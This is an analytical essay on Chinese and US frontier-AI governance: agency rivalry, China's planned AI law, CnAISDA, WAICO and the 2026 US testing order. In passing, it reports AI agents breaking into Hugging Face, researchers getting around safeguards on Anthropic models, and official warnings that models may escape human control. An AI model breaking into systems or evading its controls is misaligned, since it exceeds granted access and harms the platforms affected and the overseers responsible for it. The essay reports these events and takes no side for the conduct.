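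The control-and-growth account also fits the evidence less well than it appears to. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and the economy moved together until 2025, but by their own figures, China felt behind from 2017 to 2020 while its economy grew steadily at about 6.5 percent. The crackdown on technology companies also began in 2020, when the economy grew only 2.3 percent. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, that November.

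Technological confidence alone fits all three periods, and considering the economy as well adds little to the explanation. But three periods are too few to show that the pattern will continue, and their boundaries were drawn after the fact.

In July 2023, just before the softer text came out, Sheehan, a specialist in China's AI policy, wrote that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that the science ministry's profile might rise. He was right that the CAC would face more competition, but the economic planners gained most, not the science ministry. Earlier that year, the government had restructured the ministry and moved some of its divisions and its control over research funds to other departments.

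### Labels and frontier risks after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. If China tightens control when it is confident in its technology, it should have tightened its AI rules after that release.

In March 2025, China's internet regulator (the CAC), the industry and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on labelling AI-generated content. The economic planning agency (the NDRC) didn't sign them. Under the rules, which took effect in September, services must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a notice saying that AI made an image, and a hidden label in the file's metadata.

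Both accounts predict a binding rule on content, issued without the planners at a time of high confidence. Routine could also have led to such a rule, since the 2022 deepfake rules already required labels and the CAC only had to extend them. So the labelling rules don't help much in choosing between the explanations.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is more revealing. Technical bodies working under the CAC's guidance released it on September 15, 2025, a year after the first version. It goes well beyond political content to cover risks such as AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons and AI that escapes human control, and it suggests ways to grade and respond to them. But the framework is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

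The leadership's confidence was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the CAC's side of the government produced a binding rule for labels but only advice about catastrophic risks. Capacity may explain the difference, since labels are inexpensive and familiar, while nobody was sure how to test for loss of control. Another possible explanation is rivalry, because technical guidance doesn't need other ministries' approval, and binding duties on developers of frontier models would affect industry, science and investment policy. Drafts or ministry comments could distinguish between these explanations, but neither is public.

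In either case, a forecaster can use the same pattern. Chinese rules that fit the CAC's existing procedures tend to become binding quickly, while rules on frontier risks tend to start as guidance, even when officials describe the danger in strong terms.

### The law that keeps being planned

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law to be prepared for submission to the legislature. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to the push for growth after ChatGPT. But the draft was still in the plan when Chinese confidence in the country's AI was lowest, and it disappeared a few months after DeepSeek restored that confidence. A weak economy could explain this timing, but changes in technological confidence clearly don't.

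The AI law returned to the agenda in March 2026, when the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation. On May 11 the State Council published a plan to accelerate comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development. The legislature's standing committee released its own plan the same day, listing AI among its preparatory projects. Under that plan, "relevant parties" are to do the research and drafting, and the committee will consider a bill if circumstances allow. *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an article in the official newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), quotes both plans.

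The NDRC has since become the law's most visible promoter. On July 31 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up work on the law while balancing development with safety, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a short item from the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体). The state broadcaster's summary, 央视新闻's *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026), adds that the NDRC planned systems for monitoring AI risks, giving early warnings and responding to emergencies.

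On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, went further, saying China would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report from the news outlet Caixin (财新网). *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), an article by the research arm of the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the details. Developers and operators would need to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods to reduce the cost of complying, and each industry would have regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision with more room for mistakes.

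We would expect transition periods and sandboxes from an economic planner. The disclosure duties are harder to reconcile with the idea that the NDRC's job is to weaken safety rules. 第一财经's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026) reported that the NDRC also published a plan for international AI cooperation in July that includes sharing information about threats. Like any agency, the NDRC may want safety rules that it helps to administer, or it may be repeating a position that the leadership has approved.

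Phoenix links the November announcement to that summer's AI accidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The accidents may have made the law more urgent, but they can't have started the push, because the State Council had promised to speed up comprehensive legislation two months before the break-in.

#### Who is writing it, and when will it pass?

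As of November 4, 2026, China still had no national AI law, according to 财新网. The government hasn't said which body is leading the draft. The NDRC is a plausible candidate because it keeps speaking about the law, but an agency can announce a law at a press conference without having written it.

Whoever drafts the text will probably have to get it past the Justice Ministry, which draws up the State Council's yearly legislative plan and reviews bills before they go to the legislature. In September a deputy justice minister said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects that year. 中国网's *司法部：“十五五”时期持续加强重点领域、新兴领域、涉外领域制度供给* (2026), a report on the official news site China.com.cn, names bills on finance and road traffic that had reached the legislature, but none on AI.

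The traffic bill sets up a safety system for self-driving cars. He Rong presented it to the legislature's standing committee in August, according to 张's (2026) People's Daily report, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*. Rules for self-driving cars had therefore moved ahead of the general AI law.

The delay doesn't need a stalemate between the CAC and the NDRC to explain it, since Truex found that about half of Chinese laws miss the period set for them in legislative plans. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told 法治日报 that China has deliberately made narrow rules first. He argued that a law that tried to cover everything too early could end up as a set of empty principles. Local governments have also been experimenting, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook (瞭望), describes their AI laws as scouting the way for later national safety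 rules.

This cautious approach also happens to suit agencies that don't want to give up power. Under the present system, the CAC can keep issuing its own rules. A general law would have to specify who is in charge of frontier models or leave the question open. Dai Xin, a Peking University law professor whom 法治日报 interviewed alongside Zhi, said the law should concentrate on the overall framework, including which bodies decide which questions. Any fight among ministries over the law is probably about that division of authority.

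The published draft will therefore be a better test than anything so far. Zhi suggests moving algorithm registration and security assessments from ministry rules into higher-level law. If the draft does that and names the CAC as the lead regulator, the planners' rise will have changed less than it seemed to. If it gives the NDRC the job of coordinating AI safety, or requires its consent before other agencies impose new duties on developers, the NDRC will have gained a lasting veto. If it leaves supervision to "relevant departments", Jiang's finding about unclear laws suggests the implementing regulations will be slow to appear.

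The vague version seems most likely, along with sandboxes, transition periods and the CAC's existing content controls. The bill is unlikely to become law before mid-2027, because bills usually go through two or three readings, often months apart, and this one had not reached its first by early November.

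## Can China's foreign ministry deliver what it promises abroad?

On November 6, 2026, the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the international agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the vote. The foreign minister had signed the agreement less than four months earlier. China's national AI law was still waiting for its first reading when the committee voted.

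A domestic law has to settle which ministry is in charge of what, but nothing in WAICO's published aims requires a Chinese regulator, planner or general to change anything. Most of China's international promises on AI safety have been similarly undemanding. This may be because the foreign ministry is weak or because China's leaders prefer such promises.

### Who made the promises?

The foreign ministry usually represents China in AI diplomacy, but more senior people made most of the big promises. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event. A vice minister of science and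 technology represented China at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

| Promise | Who spoke for China | What it implied at home | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global AI Governance Initiative**, October 2023 | Xi | Testing graded by risk; AI always under human control | Safety frameworks from technical bodies guided by the CAC |
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | Science ministry | Attention to catastrophic risks from frontier models | A network of research institutes, with no power over companies |
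| **Global AI Governance Action Plan**, July 2025 | Li | A system for testing AI risks; sharing information about threats | A second and third safety framework; no agency with the power to test frontier models |
| **WAICO**, proposed July 2025 | Li, then Xi; the foreign minister signed | Hosting and ratifying | Ratified in November 2026 |

WAICO has moved fastest. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on July 16, 2026, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, though WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*,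 2026). By November it had 38 founding members. China was the first of them to approve the agreement, and the organisation was not yet fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but it plans mostly to help developing countries build AI capacity. It is barely an AI safety commitment, so its quick ratification is weak evidence of how China would handle a demanding one.

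The 2023 initiative did lead to safety work at home. In September 2024, the technical bodies under the CAC that write the AI Safety Governance Framework presented its first version as a way to implement Xi's initiative. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the 2026 version warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The promise made abroad therefore reached an agency that could act on it, the CAC, which already had the staff and procedures for such work. There is no public sign that the foreign ministry directed any of it.

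### The plenum's promise

In July 2024 the Communist Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In the decision it adopted there, the party called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The party made this promise to a domestic audience, but China would need such a system to keep its promises abroad.

The wording fit several quite different programmes. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that the sentence appeared in a section on large-scale threats to the public, such as natural disasters, which suggests that the drafters had serious dangers in mind. But the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built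 Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A senior official in Jiangsu province then wrote in the People's Daily that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology".

Some Chinese scientists wanted a testing institute like the ones Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, publicly called for one that July. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions they hoped would become the national institute, and people created websites claiming to represent it.

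What emerged in February 2025 was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its leaders presented at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions:

- **Universities and academic institutes**, above all Tsinghua University, where the association has its address and phone number, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **State-backed laboratories**, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
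- **Research bodies under the industry ministry**, namely the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

CCID stands out from the others because it is a think tank broadly focused on industrial development, with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the development side against the safety specialists.

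The network's backers are better connected than its legal status suggests. Besides Yao, they include Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu isn't on the association's website but wrote a newspaper article about its launch. The network's leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though they couldn't establish what the relationship is.

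Several members of CnAISDA test models, but the network itself does not. The members' tests range from checking for politically unwelcome output to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The network has no known power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release, or to give instructions to a ministry. According to Geopolitechs, it started without a secretariat or an executive body.

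Its main domestic activity so far has been to put its name to company promises. In July 2025 it reissued voluntary commitments that CAICT had organised, with a little more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek didn't join the new round and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them.

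The party has not necessarily broken its promise. The plenum set a 2029 deadline for completing its reforms, and the promised "system" could consist of the CAC's registry, the safety frameworks and the planned AI law, without a new agency. But around mid-2026, two years after the plenum, Asia Society found that Beijing still lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

### Why a network instead of an agency?

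Rivalry is a plausible explanation. Several groups competed for the role, seven months passed between the plenum and the launch, and a network let the government avoid choosing among them. The members named by Singer and colleagues and by Asia Society include two bodies under the industry ministry and none under the CAC, even though the CAC runs the only compulsory checks on Chinese models. An official trying to limit conflict between the two might well have left the CAC's powers alone and given the industry ministry's researchers a place in a network that didn't threaten those powers.

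But the known competitors were institutes, not ministries, and professors who want to run a national laboratory can't veto its creation. There is no public record of a formal proposal for a testing agency, or of the CAC, the industry ministry or anyone else objecting to one. This explanation has therefore neither failed nor clearly passed a hoop test.

China's leaders can also create agencies when they want them. In 2023 they set up the National Data Administration under the NDRC and moved some of the CAC's duties to it. If Xi had wanted a testing agency in 2024, a turf fight probably wouldn't have stopped him for long. But the push for growth that had softened the 2023 rules gave him a reason not to want one, because a strong agency might have slowed Chinese companies down.

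Asia Society calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design" because Xi has spread the AI portfolio among senior leaders instead of giving it to a single chain of command. If that is right, the division among agencies is real but partly Xi's doing. An analyst who treats the state as a single actor and one who studies its bureaucracies could describe the same arrangement and disagree only about which part of it to call the cause.

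The foreign audience mattered. The international network of safety institutes had started without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted CnAISDA as a bid to take part in international discussions on AI safety. Its promoters described it in English as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its English name puts safety before development and calls the body an association, while the Chinese name puts development first and calls it a research network.

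But an institute that tested models would have impressed foreigners at least as much, so their presence explains why China launched something in Paris, but not why it launched something so weak. France, India and Canada had also chosen networks, which made a network respectable, but nobody abroad was demanding one.

China's wish to be represented abroad best explains why CnAISDA exists and when it appeared. Competition among institutes helps explain why it has so many members. The leadership's lack of interest in a strong testing body best explains what CnAISDA can't do. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that a ministry's opposition blocked an agency that Xi would otherwise have approved.

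### Weak diplomats or vague leaders?

The foreign ministry can't direct the bodies that manage AI, which Asia Society attributes to the ministry's lack of technical capacity, rank and budget. It can't assess a frontier model itself and depends on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua institute where Xue is dean and Fu is honorary dean. The institute also co-hosted CnAISDA's launch, so foreigners who meet the ministry and then CnAISDA may be hearing from much the same people twice.

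Wang Yi sits on the Politburo and so outranks the head of the CAC within the party. But the CAC answers to a party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the more powerful Standing Committee. Another Standing Committee member, Ding Xuexiang, oversees the NDRC. If either agency were slow to act, Wang would have to take his complaint to someone who outranks him.

This is a good reason to doubt that the ministry could enforce a demanding promise, but it doesn't explain why the promises are so undemanding. If weak diplomats were the cause, China's pledges should become more precise when top leaders such as Xi and Li make them, because they have the authority that Wang lacks.

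In his opening speech at the Shanghai conference on July 17, 2026, Xi made promises to developing countries that were specific enough to check, but his statement on safety was not. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the promises as 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres for six groups of countries, including the African Union and BRICS, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Anyone can check in 2031 whether China provided the training places. On safety, Xi said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, so that this "thousand-*li* horse" (a legendary fast horse) could run both quickly and steadily.

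Xi was exact about aid and vague about safety in the same speech. That fits a leadership that wants influence among developing countries and doesn't want foreign limits on Chinese companies. Defenders of the bureaucratic account can reasonably reply that agencies help draft such speeches, and that a training course needs money from one or two budgets while a testing rule needs half a dozen agencies to consent. Allison's point about loose wording applies to presidents as well as diplomats. But if Xi had wanted a safety target, he could have ordered his officials to supply one, and there is no evidence that he tried.

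The foreign ministry's weakness would matter more if China made a specific promise. For instance, the ministry led China's team at the stalled AI talks with the United States in Geneva in 2024, but it could hardly have offered access to any developer's models. A forecaster should therefore check which other agencies are involved. A promise to report dangerous incidents would be more believable if the CAC or the industry ministry co-signed it, or issued instructions to companies within a few months, than if it appeared only in a foreign ministry statement.

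### What the party's own journal says

The best recent evidence on the leadership's thinking is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay published under the name Qing Yuan in the November 16 issue of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, which could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on November 27, so it was probably not a slip. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

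The proposals are much milder than the diagnosis. The essay calls for safety red lines, early warning and emergency response systems, and AI that always stays under human control. It also says that countries should choose their own models of governance and that nobody should impose a single regulatory template. Because major powers distrust each other, it proposes starting cooperation with the less sensitive subjects of climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. Cooperation on these would do little about a model that had escaped its developers. The essay names no Chinese agency to test models and doesn't call for slower development.

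This counts against the view that China's pledges are vague because its leaders don't take the danger seriously. They may take it seriously and still prefer loose promises, because they distrust the United States or want to keep their options open. The essay blames the lack of progress on American export controls and exclusive groups of countries, and doesn't mention conflict among Chinese ministries. The omission is weak evidence that there is no such conflict, since a party journal wouldn't publicize it anyway.

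It is also unclear how closely the essay reflects Xi's views. It cites his July speech as its guide, but none of the passages it quotes mentions human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. An editor at *Qiushi* wouldn't print such a sentence if it were politically dangerous, but that shows only that the view is permitted, not that it has been adopted.

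Two months earlier, in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of frontier AI, and a foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed his essay as "fearmongering". Amodei had also called for tighter chip controls against China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about his treatment of China, with little about the slowdown itself. The ministry's statement is therefore compatible with that of *Qiushi*, which also objects to export controls, though a researcher counting conflicting statements might record a split between the diplomats and the party's theorists. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that some influential Chinese policy experts were interested in slowing down, though most were sceptical.

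If the warning does reflect what Xi thinks, China's next government reorganisation will be a better test than anything in 2024. Reorganisations usually happen every five years, and the next is due in March 2028, a year before the plenum's deadline. A leader who feared losing control of AI could use it to create a testing agency or give the CAC's technical bodies clear power over frontier models. If *Qiushi* and Xi keep repeating the warning and neither reform happens in 2028, obstruction by ministries will look more likely than it does now. If the warnings fade, the simpler explanation will be that the leadership never wanted an agency very much.

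## Did agency rivalry shape how the United States tests frontier models?

Since the time of the Bletchley summit, the United States has had the kind of testing body that Andrew Yao wanted for China. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would examine frontier models only if their developers agreed. Biden's order separately required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

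Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. That ended the reporting duty but not the institute, which was part of Commerce and had never relied on compulsion. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and described it as "pro-innovation, pro-science" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

The centre kept testing models. Since November 2024 it had also led a taskforce in which experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health studied the security risks of AI models. The taskforce was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST. The agencies that fought over testing that spring had therefore been cooperating on it for a year and a half, under two presidents.

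A change of president doesn't fully explain this history. A new president did end the reporting duty, but the bigger reversal came under the same president in the spring of 2026. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the president who had promised to free AI from government constraints was preparing to vet new models.

### A director for four days

Anthropic had meanwhile announced Mythos, in April 2026, and withheld the model from the public because of its skill at finding flaws in software. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

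That month, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's new head. He lasted four days, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to Lutnick. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided on someone else. But the Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

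If the Post is right, the White House overruled Commerce on a Commerce appointment. Nobody has reported that another agency wanted the job for its own candidate, so rivalry explains little about the removal. The removal still weakened Commerce just as the argument over testing began.

### Four claims to the same job

By early May, several parts of the government had a claim to test new models. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test any model used by federal, state or local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Congress created the White House Office of the National Cyber Director to coordinate cyber policy, as Frazier (2026) notes in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*. Its director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The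 Commerce Department already had one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to banks.

On May 5 the Commerce centre announced its testing agreements with three AI companies. Three days later it took the announcement down. The Washington Post, cited in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The Post's sources called the conflict between Commerce and the national security aides a "knife fight".

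Both sides had reasonable arguments, though each agency argued for the arrangement that would have put it in charge, as Allison would have predicted. Commerce officials said that companies would stop volunteering their models if spies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. The intelligence agencies were better at hacking and had more access to secret information about threats. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access, though he wanted Commerce involved too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Uren adds that the NSA has no special expertise in biological or chemical weapons, which AI companies also worry about.

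A second quarrel was between Bessent and Cairncross. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect the financial system and critical infrastructure, and that the two disagreed over who was responsible for what. Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

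Yet both men wanted an executive order on testing. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* puts them in the same group, led by Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They largely agreed on the content of the policy but competed to control it, so a forecaster would have been wrong to treat their feud as a sign that the order would fail.

WIRED also found that Lutnick and the Pentagon played only small parts in drafting the order. Lutnick already had early access to new models through the centre, and the Pentagon's under secretary, Emil Michael, mostly wanted to secure the same access. That doesn't fit well with a fierce fight involving Commerce, unless Commerce lost early on and then concentrated on keeping what it had. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom presumably wanted their own side to win.

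### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on May 21. That morning, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telephoned to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, slow American companies and help China (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their flights. Trump told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

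Sacks had already left the White House for an outside advisory council. He had no department to protect and no formal power to stop anything, while the officials who did have departments were mostly in favour. Only Trump's veto mattered, and an official told WIRED that "resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes."

Trump agreed to the AI executive order on the night of June 1, after senior aides persuaded him that the government couldn't put off a framework forever, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed it in private the next day. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to the draft that had leaked in May.

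The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its release to trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some companies had wanted 14. The signed order also places the Secretary of Commerce above the director of NIST in the list of officials to consult. This gave Lutnick a formal place in the process without giving his department any more power to decide.

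The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day with a model would still comply with the order.

Observers disagreed about who had won. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the order as proof that the accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, were still in charge. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the judgment that it was a fairly major win for the safety side and a significant loss for Sacks. Sean Cooksey of BGR thought Sacks had won a battle and lost the war. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the bureaucratic account, which can fit any of these results if the analyst chooses the winner afterwards.

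#### Did an agency block compulsory testing?

The decisive evidence described earlier, a compulsory draft rewritten after an agency objected, has not appeared. The leaked draft was already voluntary before Sacks called, and it included a statement that it did not authorise any licensing scheme.

An agency could have won the argument over compulsory testing before the leaked draft was written. The early plan for Pentagon tests shows that somebody had considered making tests compulsory, at least for models that governments use, but nobody has reported who dropped the idea or why. Days before the cancelled ceremony, more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had asked him to make testing mandatory, and he then refused to sign even a voluntary order. If every agency had backed a compulsory scheme, the chance that he would have accepted it is perhaps one in five.

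### Which parts of the order tell the theories apart?

Bureaucratic politics predicts a narrow, voluntary scheme shared among several agencies. A unitary-actor model predicts a scheme that fits the threat and the race with China. The third account, that the outcome depends on the president, needs adjusting because Trump was president throughout, but a version based on his preferences can still make predictions. The table compares all three with the text in the Federal Register.

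| What the order contains | Rival agencies | One state facing a threat | The president's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary access, no licensing** | Expected | Expected, because of the race with China | Expected |
| **Up to 30 days, cut from 90** | No clear prediction | Expected | Expected |
| **A classified test of hacking ability only** | Expected, since it suits the NSA and Treasury | Partly: it fits Mythos but leaves out biology | No clear prediction |
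| **Three lead agencies, with three more offices to consult** | Expected | Not expected | Partly: Trump trusted Bessent |
| **Commerce left out of deciding which models count** | Expected | Partly: hacking is the NSA's field | No clear prediction |

The voluntary terms don't help us choose between the theories, because all of them predict such terms. Nor do they distinguish the two presidents, since the centre's testing was also voluntary under Biden. The terms may be voluntary partly because a president usually needs a statute to compel companies.

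The cut from 90 days to 30 is evidence against the agency-rivalry explanation, or at least limits how much rivalry can explain. No agency is known to have asked for the cut. The pressure came from companies and from Sacks, and Trump said he rejected the 90-day draft because of the race with China. A state weighing security against speed could have chosen 30 days for the same reason, so the cut is consistent with both the unitary-actor model and an explanation based on the president's preferences.

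The division of labour is the best evidence for bureaucratic politics, because a single actor choosing the best agency for each task would be unlikely to divide the work this way. The three lead agencies (the Treasury, the NSA and CISA) must consult Commerce, Cairncross's office and the president's science adviser. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it unclear why a finance ministry should run the clearinghouse instead of CISA or NIST, and suspected that Bessent's outsized role was the reason. CSIS adds that the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise are left in consulting roles at the clearinghouse.

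Commerce's position also suggests that rivalry played a part. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. Commerce isn't on that list, although its centre had been testing frontier models for longer than any of them. Secrecy could explain this without rivalry, because the benchmark is classified and the NSA is used to handling such material. But the centre had worked with the NSA on security testing since 2024, which makes that explanation less convincing.

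The restriction to hacking is harder to interpret. Mythos had frightened officials with its hacking ability, so a state responding to the latest threat would have started there. But biological weapons were also a known danger, and the centre already tested for them. The narrow scope closely matches the remits of the three lead agencies, so their interests probably influenced it, though the drafters may also have assumed that the centre would keep testing for biological weapons.

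Rivalry seems to have affected who does the testing much more than how strict it is. If the agencies had agreed in April, the order would probably still have been voluntary and the window would still have shrunk, but Commerce would have had a bigger role. The fighting may also have delayed the order, though not by much. Trump signed it about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which is quick for a measure involving half a dozen agencies. He signed it less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony, after which The Next Web had described federal AI policy as paralysed.

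### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, which relied on voluntary cooperation, the government imposed a binding requirement on Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Bessent. Within about a day, on June 12, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

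Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Both were back by July 1. Rasser says Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days offline.

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was doubtful because the software never leaves the country when someone abroad types a question into a model on an American server. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to that kind of remote use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also describes the existing rules as a strained fit.

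The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

If Sacks was right, the unitary-actor model explains the urgency well, because a state that believes a weapon is loose doesn't wait for a framework. It explains less well how the government used the technical evidence, because a state that was measuring the threat would have relied more on its testers. The Commerce centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But the results had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the outcome to a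 "war of influence" among people close to Trump. The government also reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking skills.

The agency account is partly right. Axios reported that Lutnick, whom some officials had regarded as out of favour, was suddenly "back in the game". He could use his export licensing power without asking the Treasury or the NSA to share it. But the complaint reached Lutnick through the Treasury, and the two departments acted together within a day, which isn't how rivals usually behave. The conflict came afterwards, when Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and Bessent's quarrel with Cairncross got worse.

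Allison's organisational model best explains the form of the action. Commerce had a standard letter for imposing a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the usual rule-making, and had used it to block sales of advanced chips to China. When it needed to stop an AI model quickly, it used the same letter. The government had no procedure for a smaller step, such as suspending one feature while someone checked Amazon's claim.

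On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Officials delayed the wider release for 12 days, clearing it on July 8, before the voluntary framework was finished.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes all this as a stark contradiction of the June order. It certainly contradicts the order's spirit, but not necessarily its wording. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. It doesn't forbid one under another law, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers. Commerce could therefore impose a licence without breaking the order.

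### Who controls the centre?

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials had told the Commerce centre to pause its public reports while the government put the new order into effect. The centre had published its evaluations until then, and it stopped a week after the NSA took over the central decision. This timing seems to favour the agency theories, which predict that changing the responsible agency will change what a government delivers.

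Republican senator Budd objected in *CAISI Letter* (2026), asking the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and copied Lutnick, whose department includes the centre.

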